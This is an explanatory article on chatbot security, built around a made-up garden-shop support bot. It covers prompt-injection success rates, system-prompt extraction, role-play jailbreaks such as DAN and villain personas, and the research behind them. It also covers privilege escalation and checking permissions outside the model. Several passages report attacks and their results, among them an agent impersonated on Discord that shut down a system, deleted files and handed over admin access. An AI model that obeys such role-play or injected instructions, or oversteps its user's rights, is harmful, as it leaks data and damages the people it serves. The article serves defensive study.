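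An early version of GPT-Red found that fake reasoning works as a direct injection, apparently through the same weakness that Ye and colleagues exploited. These attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but it doesn't show what the model has learned. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist by recognising familiar attacks, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's figures come partly from settings that GPT-Red hadn't trained on, so the resistance carries over to new situations, though the attacker is the same. Running role probes on a model before and after this training would help test the claim. If the false reasoning still scored as the model's own and the model just did not act on it, Ye and colleagues would be right.

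An older case shows why outsiders need to test a trained instruction hierarchy. In 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini as a model trained to follow such a hierarchy, and press coverage said it would block the "ignore all previous instructions" trick. *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* reports that Johann got past the developer's instructions using default settings.

### Direct and indirect attacks on recent models

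System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models, now give separate results for the two kinds of injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers September's stronger model, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports an October update. OpenAI usually publishes the share of attacks that a model resisted, but the table gives the share that succeeded.

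| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | 0.01% | 2.87% |

Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones against all three models, and nearly 300 times as often against GPT-6 Sol. Good resistance to direct attacks is therefore weak evidence that a bot is safe if it also reads product reviews or emails.

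The percentages are averages over single attempts, but a persistent attacker can try more than once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, estimated an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 indirect attempts would succeed against Astra, down from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan selected attacks from its own competitions for this benchmark, so the difference from OpenAI's 0.21 percent reflects both harder attacks and repetition. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

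The figures for direct injection also depend on who is attacking. GPT-Red or models like it generated the attacks in OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI had trained the defending models against the same kind of attacker. Ye and colleagues point to studies from 2025 in which people who adapted their attacks nearly always got past models with almost perfect benchmark scores. OpenAI's newer models have had far more of this adversarial training, but a customer with a new idea would still test them differently than GPT-Red does.

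Willison describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a planted secret. Nobody succeeded. The agent's prompt included instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of something in an email. If the attempts had been independent and equally strong, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05 percent with 95 percent confidence. Real attackers copy one another and their attempts vary in quality, so the upper limit on the success rate could be higher for a skilled attacker. Willison agrees that AI companies' training has made these attacks much harder, but advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

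### Why a system prompt should hold no secrets

The same training has not made system prompts confidential. *Just Ask* (2026) describes an automated attacker that obtained the system prompts of all 41 models it targeted, including 12 commercial ones from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It needed 2.8 turns on average. Simple techniques were enough in 86 percent of the successes, and only the leading commercial models required elaborate ones. Some assistants with web search refused direct requests but described what they were set up to do when the attacker avoided the words "system prompt".

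The results in *Just Ask* differ from OpenAI's figures partly because success was measured differently. The 0.01 percent rate is an average over single attempts at many goals, whereas *Just Ask* gave each model several turns and counted whether the attacker eventually succeeded. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as an extracted prompt, because an outsider usually has no original to compare it with.

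Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, have done no better. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* cites a 2025 survey of 14,904 of them, in which 92.2 percent were vulnerable to system prompt extraction. Filters that look for extraction attempts catch the obvious ones, but *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* finds these filters weaker against an attacker who adapts over several messages.

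A defence that works most of the time is poorly suited to protecting a secret, because one leak is enough to expose it. If each attempt had a 0.01 percent chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one leak, and the first person to obtain FERN20 could post it for every other customer to see. The shop can carry on after a pirate poem, but after a leak it has to change the code, and the new code is no safer in the same prompt.

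The garden shop doesn't need to tell the model the code. Its checkout can recognise a logged-in member of staff and apply the discount itself, and the software that runs the order function can hold the password for the order database. No wording can make the model reveal a secret it has never received. The prompt then contains only the bot's tone, subject and rules. These can also leak and show an attacker which functions exist and which restrictions to work around, so the shop's own software has to enforce any rule whose failure would do real harm.

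## Why role play can weaken a refusal

The garden shop can keep FERN20 out of the context, but it can't remove what the model learned in training. Suppose a customer asks how to kill a neighbour's tree without anyone noticing. The model probably knows enough to answer, and unless the shop has added filters, only its trained tendency to refuse stops it from doing so. Role play is one of the most common ways to weaken that tendency.

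### What the frame changes

The customer could instead ask for a scene in which a bitter old gardener tells his nephew how he once killed such a tree. The information is the same, but the model is now writing as the gardener instead of as a helpful assistant, and in the stories it learned from, a man like that would answer.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) treats the assistant as one of the characters a model can play. The researchers had three open models answer the same questions in 275 roles and compared the models' internal states. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant, with reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The researchers then tried 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question. Depending on the model, 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5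 percent when the models received the question alone.

In two of the models, limiting how far the internal state could move away from the assistant character cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of ability. This is good evidence that the change of character helps cause the harmful replies. Distance from the assistant doesn't fully explain them, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from it and the demon gives more harmful replies.

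Putting a question about killing the tree in a crime story also makes it look like research for fiction instead of a plan, and the model has no way to check. "I can't help with that" is a normal reply to a plain question, but in the middle of the gardener's speech it breaks the instruction to stay in character and is an unlikely next line in a story, so the first words of a refusal start with a lower probability.

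Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured how much each part of a role-play prompt contributes. They divided four prompts into a persona, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions about the task, its rules and the form of the answer. Four open models refused between 41.0 and 99.4 percent of the plain requests, but at most 10.4 percent with the full role play. Adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 53.7 percentage points on average. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4 points, and adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. All four prompts used sober settings such as military intelligence or historical analysis, and a more vivid persona might matter more.

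The model does not simply overlook the harm. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Let r be the difference between the average internal states for the two versions when the researchers asked plainly, and δ the same difference inside the role play. The score

(δ · r) / (r · r)

is near 1 if the difference survives the role play and near 0 if it disappears. Where role play had turned a refusal into an answer, the score in the later layers of the model was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request. Over the tokens that introduce the reply, it was only 0.09 to 0.14. When the model still refused despite the role play, the second score was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

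The model thus still separates harmful from harmless requests as it processes them, but much less of that difference remains at the point where the reply begins. Restoring the difference there brought refusals back, in some settings every time, so its loss is at least part of the reason role play weakens refusals. A related edit, meant to undo the scenario's effect, also raised Gemma 2's refusal rate on harmless requests by 87.4 percentage points, so it would be a poor defence. For most of the models, the role-play prompts also lacked a standard system message that the plain prompts had, but Gemma 2 had no system message in either case and showed the same pattern.

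Strengthening the refusal may not be enough if the persona stays in place. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), amplifying the internal signal for refusal left role-play attacks with a success rate of 38.0 percent. The rate was 79.5 percent when the persona signal was suppressed instead, and 17.5 percent with both changes. The paper attributes the need for both changes to a conflict between the two signals, which it found only in models that aren't transformers. Most chat models are transformers, so the result may matter less for an ordinary support bot.

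### Kinds of role play

| Kind | Structure | Example in the garden shop |
|---|---|---|
| Named persona | A character with a history and traits that make an answer plausible | The bitter gardener, with a life story |
| "Unrestricted AI" | A second chatbot that supposedly has no rules, often with its own label for replies | A rival plant bot that answers everything |
| Fictional scene | A story, play or game in which somebody has to explain the forbidden thing | A chapter of a crime novel about the tree |
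| Gradual fiction | Several messages that start harmlessly and bring the story closer to the request | A village feud that reaches the tree in the sixth message |

The best-known "unrestricted AI" is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that ChatGPT users passed around in many versions. The prompt states that the character has no restrictions, which reveals its aim. A named persona can leave that statement out. In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) used long biographies of invented characters whose traits conflict with those of a harmless assistant. When they later extended the study to newer models, GPT-4.1-mini, released in 2025, gave dangerous information for all 40 of their questions. Famous real villains such as Hitler or Pablo Escobar did not work, apparently because their names made the purpose obvious.

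Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, give some idea of how often people choose each kind. They had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, and labelled the techniques in 1,364 conversations. Impersonation and fiction appeared in 696 of them, more than any other family, and 15.1 percent of these conversations succeeded. Plain requests without any technique succeeded 6.4 percent of the time. Among the conversations that combined techniques, 331 used a role, and in 240 of those the role was an AI. (The researchers put characters with supposed administrator rights in a separate family.)

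DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations. Gradually adding problematic material over several messages, with no other technique, succeeded in 12 of 36. These samples are small, and some of the tasks, such as extracting a hidden word, did not test trained refusals.

Longer conversations can also move a model away from its usual assistant character without an attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, Lu and colleagues found that their models stayed close to this character when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it when discussing emotional problems or the model's own nature. Requests to write in a particular author's voice also moved the models away. The latest message predicted a model's position well, but was only weakly related to how far the model had just moved. Gradual fiction may therefore work mainly because each new message looks normal after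 the previous ones, rather than because the model builds up momentum.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two general explanations for why jailbreaks succeed. The first, competing objectives, is that a model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring the first two into conflict with the third. The second, mismatched generalization, is that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. For example, a model may have learned to read Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, without ever seeing a refusal of a request in that form.

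To test the first explanation, they told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model gave harmful answers to 22 percent of 32 requests, but to only 6 percent when the required opening was "Hello!". When they told it to avoid the usual words of a refusal, it gave harmful answers to 25 percent of the requests, and when they reversed those rules, it gave none. The wording of the instructions therefore mattered, as would be expected if following instructions competes with refusing.

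Wei and colleagues classify DAN as a case of competing objectives. Its many detailed rules about playing the character draw on the model's training to follow instructions, and the label that opens each reply makes a refusal unlikely to follow. The bitter gardener prompt works in much the same way, since the request to write a scene is legitimate and the model can fulfil it only by writing the gardener's lines. The large effect of the closing instructions in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments also fits this explanation.

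Mismatched generalization may also apply to role play, although Wei and colleagues don't make that connection. If most refusals in a model's training follow short, direct requests, the model may not have learned to refuse the same request from a character in a story. In measurements by Chowdhury and colleagues, the models still separated harmful from harmless requests inside the role play, so the step from that distinction to a refusal is more likely to fail to carry over than the distinction itself.

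A popular role-play prompt known as AIM got harmful answers from GPT-4 for 75 percent of 32 harmful requests and from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo for 97 percent, but Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused every time. Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role play. But Claude also refused a harmless request under the same role-play prompts, and at least one of the other attacks worked on it for each of the 32 harmful requests. The training seems to have taught the model to refuse a certain kind of prompt, with less effect on how it treated the request inside. These figures are dated, since the models are more than three years old.

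The two explanations suggest different remedies. More varied training examples should reduce mismatched generalization, but competing objectives would remain as long as developers want a model that writes convincing villains and also refuses harmful requests. Wei and colleagues expected that making models larger would not by itself solve either problem.

### Ordinary personas can help or hinder an attack

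A persona can come from the system prompt instead of the attack. The garden shop's system prompt might tell the bot to be a cheerful gardening expert, and a customer could then try a jailbreak developed on the same model without that instruction. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They use "operational state" to mean the condition that earlier context puts a model in, here a system prompt that describes a personality.

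The researchers tested seven open models, most from 2023 and 2024, with three automated attacks. PAIR has a second model rewrite the request, LAA uses the target's token probabilities, and AutoDAN evolves human-written jailbreaks with full access to the target. The researchers prepared each attack for 50 harmful requests against the model without a persona, then sent the same text to the model under five personas, one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits. The temperature was 0, and a reply counted as a success only if GPT-4, the judge, gave it 10 out of 10. Without an attack, the models gave no harmful answers under any persona.

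| Model and attack | Persona | Success without persona | Success with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, LAA | Conscientious | 2% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN | Conscientious | 16% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN | Agreeable | 54% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, AutoDAN | Agreeable | 8% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B, AutoDAN | Any of the five | 0% | 0% |

At least one persona raised the attack's success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. The largest increase was 56 percentage points, and the largest decrease was 52. The conscientious persona produced the largest increase with one attack but no change with another on the same model. The agreeable persona lowered the success rate on one model and raised it on another, so none of the five traits is dangerous or safe in itself.

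The traits ranked more consistently when the model and attack were fixed. Park and colleagues reworded each persona ten times for Llama 2 13B under LAA, and the order of the traits from most to least vulnerable stayed the same, but the attack success rates changed. The original agreeable persona had a success rate of 6 percent, below the 14 percent without any persona, while its reworded versions averaged 18.4 percent.

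Job descriptions taken from a public collection of prompts had even larger effects. With Llama 2 7B under LAA, the role of a creative writing coach raised the success rate from 2 to 86 percent, and all fifteen roles tested raised it to at least 10 percent. The role of a data analyst raised the rate to 74 percent on that model but lowered it from 14 to 12 percent on the larger Llama 2 13B.

The 56-point increase didn't appear on two other sets of harmful requests, where Llama 2 7B gave no successful answers under any persona. The researchers scored those sets with a different judge, which checked only for typical refusal words. That judge tends to overcount successes, so it probably doesn't explain the zeros. The size of these effects also depends on the requests. A result for the bare model could be far too high or too low for the garden shop's bot, which has its own system prompt.

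### Role play against the models of 2026

Fixed role-play templates now almost never work on the strongest models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests and later added Fable 5.1. Uncensored open models wrote the attacks. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful.

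| Attack | How it works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Six ready-made disguises, one of them DAN-style role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | One rewording, without feedback from the target | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | Repeated rewriting after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Tree search | Many rewordings, dropping the weak ones | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

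Franco gives only a combined success rate for the six templates, but the counts put an upper limit on the rate for role play. Each template had 7,826 attempts, and all six together succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. Even if the DAN-style template had produced every success, its rate would be about 1 percent on Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent on Fable 5.

Role play is harder to assess when the attacker adapts it to the request. It is one of the persuasion strategies, along with appeals to authority and hypothetical questions, and the rewriting attacks can also use it. Franco found that Fable 5.1 complied most often when the request had a plausible professional setting, such as a researcher studying coercion or a novelist writing a violent scene. Persuasion and tree search together succeeded 45.6 percent of the time for requests about psychological manipulation. Believable reasons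 for a request seem to have kept working after characters without rules stopped working.

Fable 5.1 came after Fable 5 but did worse in both tests they shared. Part of the difference may be because Franco used a newer model to attack Fable 5.1. Fable 5 also gave empty replies, which can never count as harmful, to almost half of the attempts. Among the attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7 percent of the time on Fable 5, 10.1 percent on Opus 4.8 and 12.1 percent on Fable 5.1. Persuasion still succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 (9.5 percent) than on Fable 5 (0.7 percent), so the newer model is probably easier to persuade. PAIR covered only 27 of the 55 kinds of harm on Fable 5 and 38 on Opus 4.8.

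Anthropic's system cards also describe uneven progress. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is a much narrower claim than finding no harmful replies, and its safety comparison of Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 gave mixed results. It reports that Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts, where a developer could place a persona. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, and that it handled harmful requests better when the system prompt contained safety instructions. The garden shop could add such instructions with little effort.

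### A villain's voice and a harmful answer

A model playing the bitter gardener can rant about the tree for a page and gloat over its death without naming a method. That reply sounds sinister but wouldn't help anyone kill a tree. Another reply might open with a warning about the law and then give complete instructions in a friendly tone. Only the second is a successful jailbreak, but a judge that goes by tone could count the first as a success and the second as a failure.

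*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models play characters from books and scripts, and compared each decision with what the same model did without the persona. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the character would accept. Where they differed, the model was more cautious than the character. These were stories rather than jailbreaks, but they show that a model can speak as a character without going as far as the character would.

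When Lu and colleagues pushed their models' internal states towards the assistant persona, harmful replies fell much more than refusals rose. In most cases, the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. A judge that counted every non-refusal as a successful jailbreak would have missed most of this improvement.

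A harmful reply can also be mistaken for a refusal if someone reads only its first lines. Franco read a sample of replies from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful, and about a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed the manipulation tactics as things to recognise. Collu and colleagues handled such cases by giving separate scores to refusals, answers with a disclaimer and answers without one.

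Judges that search for refusal words mistake some failed attacks for successes and some successful attacks for failures. Park and colleagues compared one such judge with three human annotators on 100 replies. It agreed with the annotators' majority 62 percent of the time and counted 53.2 percent of the failed attacks as successes, while GPT-4 agreed 92 percent of the time and counted 4.8 percent as successes. Such errors also make claims about single jailbreaks hard to settle. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after the model's launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic denied it was real.

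### How competent a jailbroken model is

A jailbroken model may give a harmful answer that is wrong, because playing a character and following elaborate rules could distract it. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly on biology, and measured how much of its normal accuracy each model lost. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

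Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy when jailbroken. A loss that size would take a model from 60 correct answers out of 100 to about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7 percent. Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. Jailbreaks based on role play and prompt injection reduced accuracy much less, by single-digit percentages for every model stronger than Haiku 4.5.

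Longer jailbreaks reduced performance more, even among those without ciphers, and performance fell further on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions of fact. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complicated prompt takes up capacity the model would otherwise use on the question, but they didn't test this. In a preliminary experiment, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent fell by 40 percent on average under a subset of the jailbreaks, so a long task done in character may go wrong more often than a single answer.

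Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether a model would leave a step out of a long set of instructions. But the stronger models lost little accuracy, so a developer shouldn't count on the persona to make the answer inaccurate. If the gardener in the scene names a method, it is probably about as accurate as the model's ordinary advice on trees.

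## How a chat user gains permissions they should not have

Instructions for secretly killing a neighbour's tree are harmful whoever asks for them. But a request for an order's delivery address may be legitimate from the buyer and not from another customer, so its wording can't show whether it should be granted. *Position*, by Siu and colleagues, reports that one member of the research team went through all 45 attack tasks in two public benchmarks for AI agents and could construct, for each one, an ordinary situation in which a legitimate user would ask for the same thing. For example, a request to add an outsider to a software project as its owner could be an attack, or it could be made because a new technical lead is starting work.

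### Three things people call privilege escalation

A customer might tell the garden shop's bot to become AdminBot, a character with unrestricted access. The bot may adopt the role and reply that it has unlocked the order system. The persona studies show that role-play can change what the model writes, but it doesn't change what the order database returns, because the database has no record of AdminBot.

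A customer might claim to be the shop's administrator, and the model might accept the claim. Whether the customer gains anything depends on how the application uses the model's conclusion.

A customer can also, without claiming anything, get the model to call a function that does something the customer has no right to do. If the shop's software runs the call, the customer has crossed an access boundary.

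*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested how five chat models responded to a user who falsely claimed to have helped develop them. None accepted the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to pose questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the answers. Claude refused because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 accepted the user as a developer after receiving answers based on public information about the models and detailed engineering explanations.

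The new status brought no new access. When Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral what had changed, both replied that they had granted no extra permissions. Llama began to describe its hidden settings, but some of its claims didn't match the Windows computer it was running on, and it still refused to reveal server names or keys. No tool ran in these tests, so the models' mistake could not cause damage.

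In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an attacker caused damage by impersonating an AI agent's owner on Discord, a chat service. In the original channel, the agent checked the attacker's user ID and detected the deception. In a new channel, it relied on the display name and the tone of the messages, and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and hand over administrator access. The application had left the model to identify the owner.

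The garden shop avoids this problem if it takes a customer's identity only from the login. A developer can still reintroduce the problem by accident, for instance by storing summaries of earlier conversations. Abbas and Xu warn that a summary might record the user as a verified developer, and a later step might treat that as fact. They recommend storing each role with its issuer and expiry date, and preventing generated text from creating or upgrading the entry.

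### The confused deputy

Programs were misusing their permissions on users' behalf long before chatbots. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in one of the company's directories, so the company had given it permission to write there. One customer named the billing file in that directory as the output file, and because of that permission, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

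Hardy blames the loss on the fact that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but no way to indicate which it was using when it opened a file.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the same failure for AI agents. If R is the set of permissions, an agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

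(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee can't access the personnel database, but the agent can, because it needs the database for administrative work.

Hardy's company could change its operating system so that the compiler specified whose authority it was using. David C doubts that anyone can make a language model similarly reliable, and calls it an "inherently confusable" deputy. Like PortSwigger, he advises developers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can call.

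### From a message to a stranger's address

Suppose someone has logged in to the garden shop as customer 1207, and the bot has the order function described earlier.

1. **The message.** Customer 1207 writes, "My order number is 48213. Where are you sending it?" The order belongs to somebody else.
2. **The tool call.** The model produces a structured request with the name of the order function and the argument 48213.
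3. **The credentials.** The shop's software runs the function. It connects to the order database with the shop's own account, which can read every order because the bot serves every customer.
4. **The missing check.** The database confirms that the shop's account may read orders. The software may also confirm that 48213 is a valid order number. Nothing compares the owner of the order with customer 1207.
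5. **The result.** The software adds the order to the context and runs the model again. The model writes a friendly reply containing the stranger's address.

The message is polite, on topic, and contains no request to ignore instructions. A model with perfect instruction-hierarchy training could still make the call, because the developer told it to look up orders. The database can't detect the problem either, because the request comes with valid credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty in longer chains, where one agent passes a task to another without passing on the limits the user set.

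Developers can easily overlook the missing check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which functions the model can call, but by default none checks whether the user may make a particular call with the values it contains. The toolkits leave that check to the developer, so the paper treats its absence as a weak default and doesn't report it as a bug.

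Models do make such calls when attackers plant instructions in what they read. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that the 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised action in 60.3 percent of trials on average, compared with 18.9 percent for the 15 flagship models. Both groups included models that did far worse than their group's average. The gap matters for support bots if, as Mellafe Zuvic assumes, companies prefer cheaper models for high-volume work.

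### A database tool that accepts any command

In PortSwigger's exercise on excessive agency, the learner has to delete the account of a user, carlos, through a shop's support chat. The learner asks the model which functions it can call and finds one named Debug SQL. By asking a second question, the learner finds out that this function accepts an entire database command. The learner can then have the model list the users table, which has a column for passwords, and delete carlos from it.

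If the model won't describe its functions, PortSwigger suggests claiming to be its developer. The claim only has to get the model to describe or use the tool, because the shop's software will run the command for any visitor.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists three root causes, and Debug SQL has all of them:

- **Excessive functionality:** a support bot has no need to run arbitrary database commands. OWASP mentions tools left over from development, and the name Debug SQL suggests that this is one.
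- **Excessive permissions:** the account that the tool uses can delete records as well as read them.
- **Excessive autonomy:** nobody has to approve the deletion.

Fixing only one of these may not be enough. A read-only database account would stop the learner from deleting carlos's account, but not from reading the passwords. A confirmation button would be useless if it appeared in the attacker's own chat window, although it can help against indirect injection, where the victim sees the button. A safer design would replace Debug SQL with narrow functions, such as one that can close only the logged-in user's account.

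OWASP compared the rankings in the 2026 edition of its list with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity comments in the list's announcement that expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency (OWASP, 2026).

### An account number taken on trust

In *LLM01 and LLM06*, an exercise from the security software company F5, learners attack the chatbot of Arcadia, a made-up finance application. The learner tells the bot that their account number has changed, gives another number, and asks for their email address and balance. The bot replies with a different customer's details. The application apparently looks up whatever number the model passes to it, so users can get other customers' data by lying about their account number.

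F5 then has the learner switch on two filters, neither of which checks who owns the account. One rejects messages that resemble prompt injection. The other removes email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and postcodes from replies. The injection is hard to detect because a customer whose account number really had changed might write the same message. If the message gets past the first filter, the second should remove the email address from the reply but would leave the balance.

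The application could avoid the problem if its balance function took the account number from the login session instead of from the model. Nothing the customer typed could then change the number. Hardy proposed something similar for the compiler, called a capability, which both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler would then write its debugging output using a capability from the customer, who had none for the billing file.

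Attackers exploited a related weakness in a real support bot in 2026. They asked Meta's bot to add a new email address to someone else's Instagram account, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*. The bot sent a verification code to that address. After the attacker typed the code into the chat, the bot displayed a button for resetting the password. Entering the code proved that the attacker could read the new mailbox, but not that they owned the Instagram account.

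Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta has since fixed the flaw, according to IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* (2026).

### From a chat reply to an administrator's account

The security company Quarkslab describes an attack in which its testers started with an ordinary account on a customer's live system and reached an administrator's account without any tool call. To protect the customer, Quarkslab demonstrates the flaws on a mock medical assistant, with a custom model in place of the original, which is no longer available. The demonstration therefore shows how the flaws combine, but not how easily the original model could be manipulated.

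| What the application trusted | Why that was a mistake | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model's replies, which the chat page displayed without making code in them harmless | A user could get the model to include code in a reply | Convert replies to plain text and restrict which scripts can run |
| Scripts on the page, which could read the login cookie | A script from an attacker could copy the cookie and use it to pose as the user | Hide the cookie from scripts |
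| Anyone who had the web address of a conversation | The addresses were predictable, and the server didn't check who owned the conversation | Check ownership on the server |

At first, the testers' code ran only in their own conversation, so the only cookie it could steal was their own. The missing ownership check let other people open that conversation through a link. If an administrator opened the link, the code would run in the administrator's browser and send the login cookie to the attacker, who could then take over the platform.

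The testers could also send the bot unlimited prompts, which let them use an automated tool to look for odd behaviour. Quarkslab mainly recommends treating every reply from the model as untrusted. Doing so would have stopped the code from running, but other users could still have read private medical conversations until the developers added the ownership check.

### Checking permissions outside the model

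One rule would have prevented the leaks and deletions in the garden shop and in the PortSwigger and F5 exercises. The application should carry out an action only if the tool's scope and the logged-in user's rights both permit it, and it should check this outside the model. If T is the set of actions that the tool may perform and U is the set that the user may perform, an action a goes ahead only if

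a ∈ T ∩ U.

Suppose the garden shop's order function is allowed to look up and cancel orders, and customers are allowed to look up or cancel their own orders and close their own accounts.

| What the model requests for customer 1207 | Tool's scope | Customer's rights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | Yes | Yes | The software runs it |
| Look up order 48213, which belongs to a stranger | Yes | No | The software refuses |
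| Close the customer's own account with the order function | No | Yes | The software refuses |
| Close a stranger's account with the order function | No | No | The software refuses |

Customer 1207 sends the message about order 48213 again, and the model may produce the same call as before. This time, the software compares the order's owner with the logged-in user, finds that they differ, and returns an error. The stranger's address never enters the context, so the model can't reveal it. The result of the comparison would be the same if the customer claimed to be the administrator or persuaded the bot to play AdminBot.

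Let q be the probability that the model makes a forbidden call, and c the probability that the software then carries it out. The probability of a breach is

q × c.

Without a check, c is 1, and the shop relies entirely on training and prompts to keep q low. A low q isn't enough because, as Harang (2024) points out in *Practical LLM Security*, even an unlikely output will eventually occur if people try often enough. With a correct check, c is 0, so the product is 0 even if the model makes the call every time.

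Mellafe Zuvic simulated a model fully controlled by an attacker, using a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to the attacker's account. LangChain's default setup carried out the call. Mellafe Zuvic then added an external check called ScopeGate, which refused the same call because the new account wasn't on the merchant's list of verified accounts. Two real models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every attempt.

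The check works only if the model can't influence the rules. Mellafe Zuvic therefore excludes any rule or list that comes from a model's output, even indirectly. If the garden shop used its model to determine what each customer may do, a message that made the model get the details of an order wrong could also make it get the customer's permissions wrong.

### Misuse within a user's rights and faulty rules

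Customers can still misuse the rights they have. A customer entitled to request refunds might falsely claim that a spade is broken, and the request would pass both parts of the rule. The shop can limit the loss by capping refunds or having staff approve large ones, as it would if customers applied through a web form.

Indirect injection can also misuse a customer's own permissions. For example, a supplier might hide an instruction in a product page that tells the bot to cancel the customer's latest order. The rule allows this because the order function may cancel orders and the customer has the right to cancel this one. David C recommends an additional principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. The bot then could not cancel a customer's order while reading a supplier's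 page. The shop could also ask the customer to confirm each cancellation.

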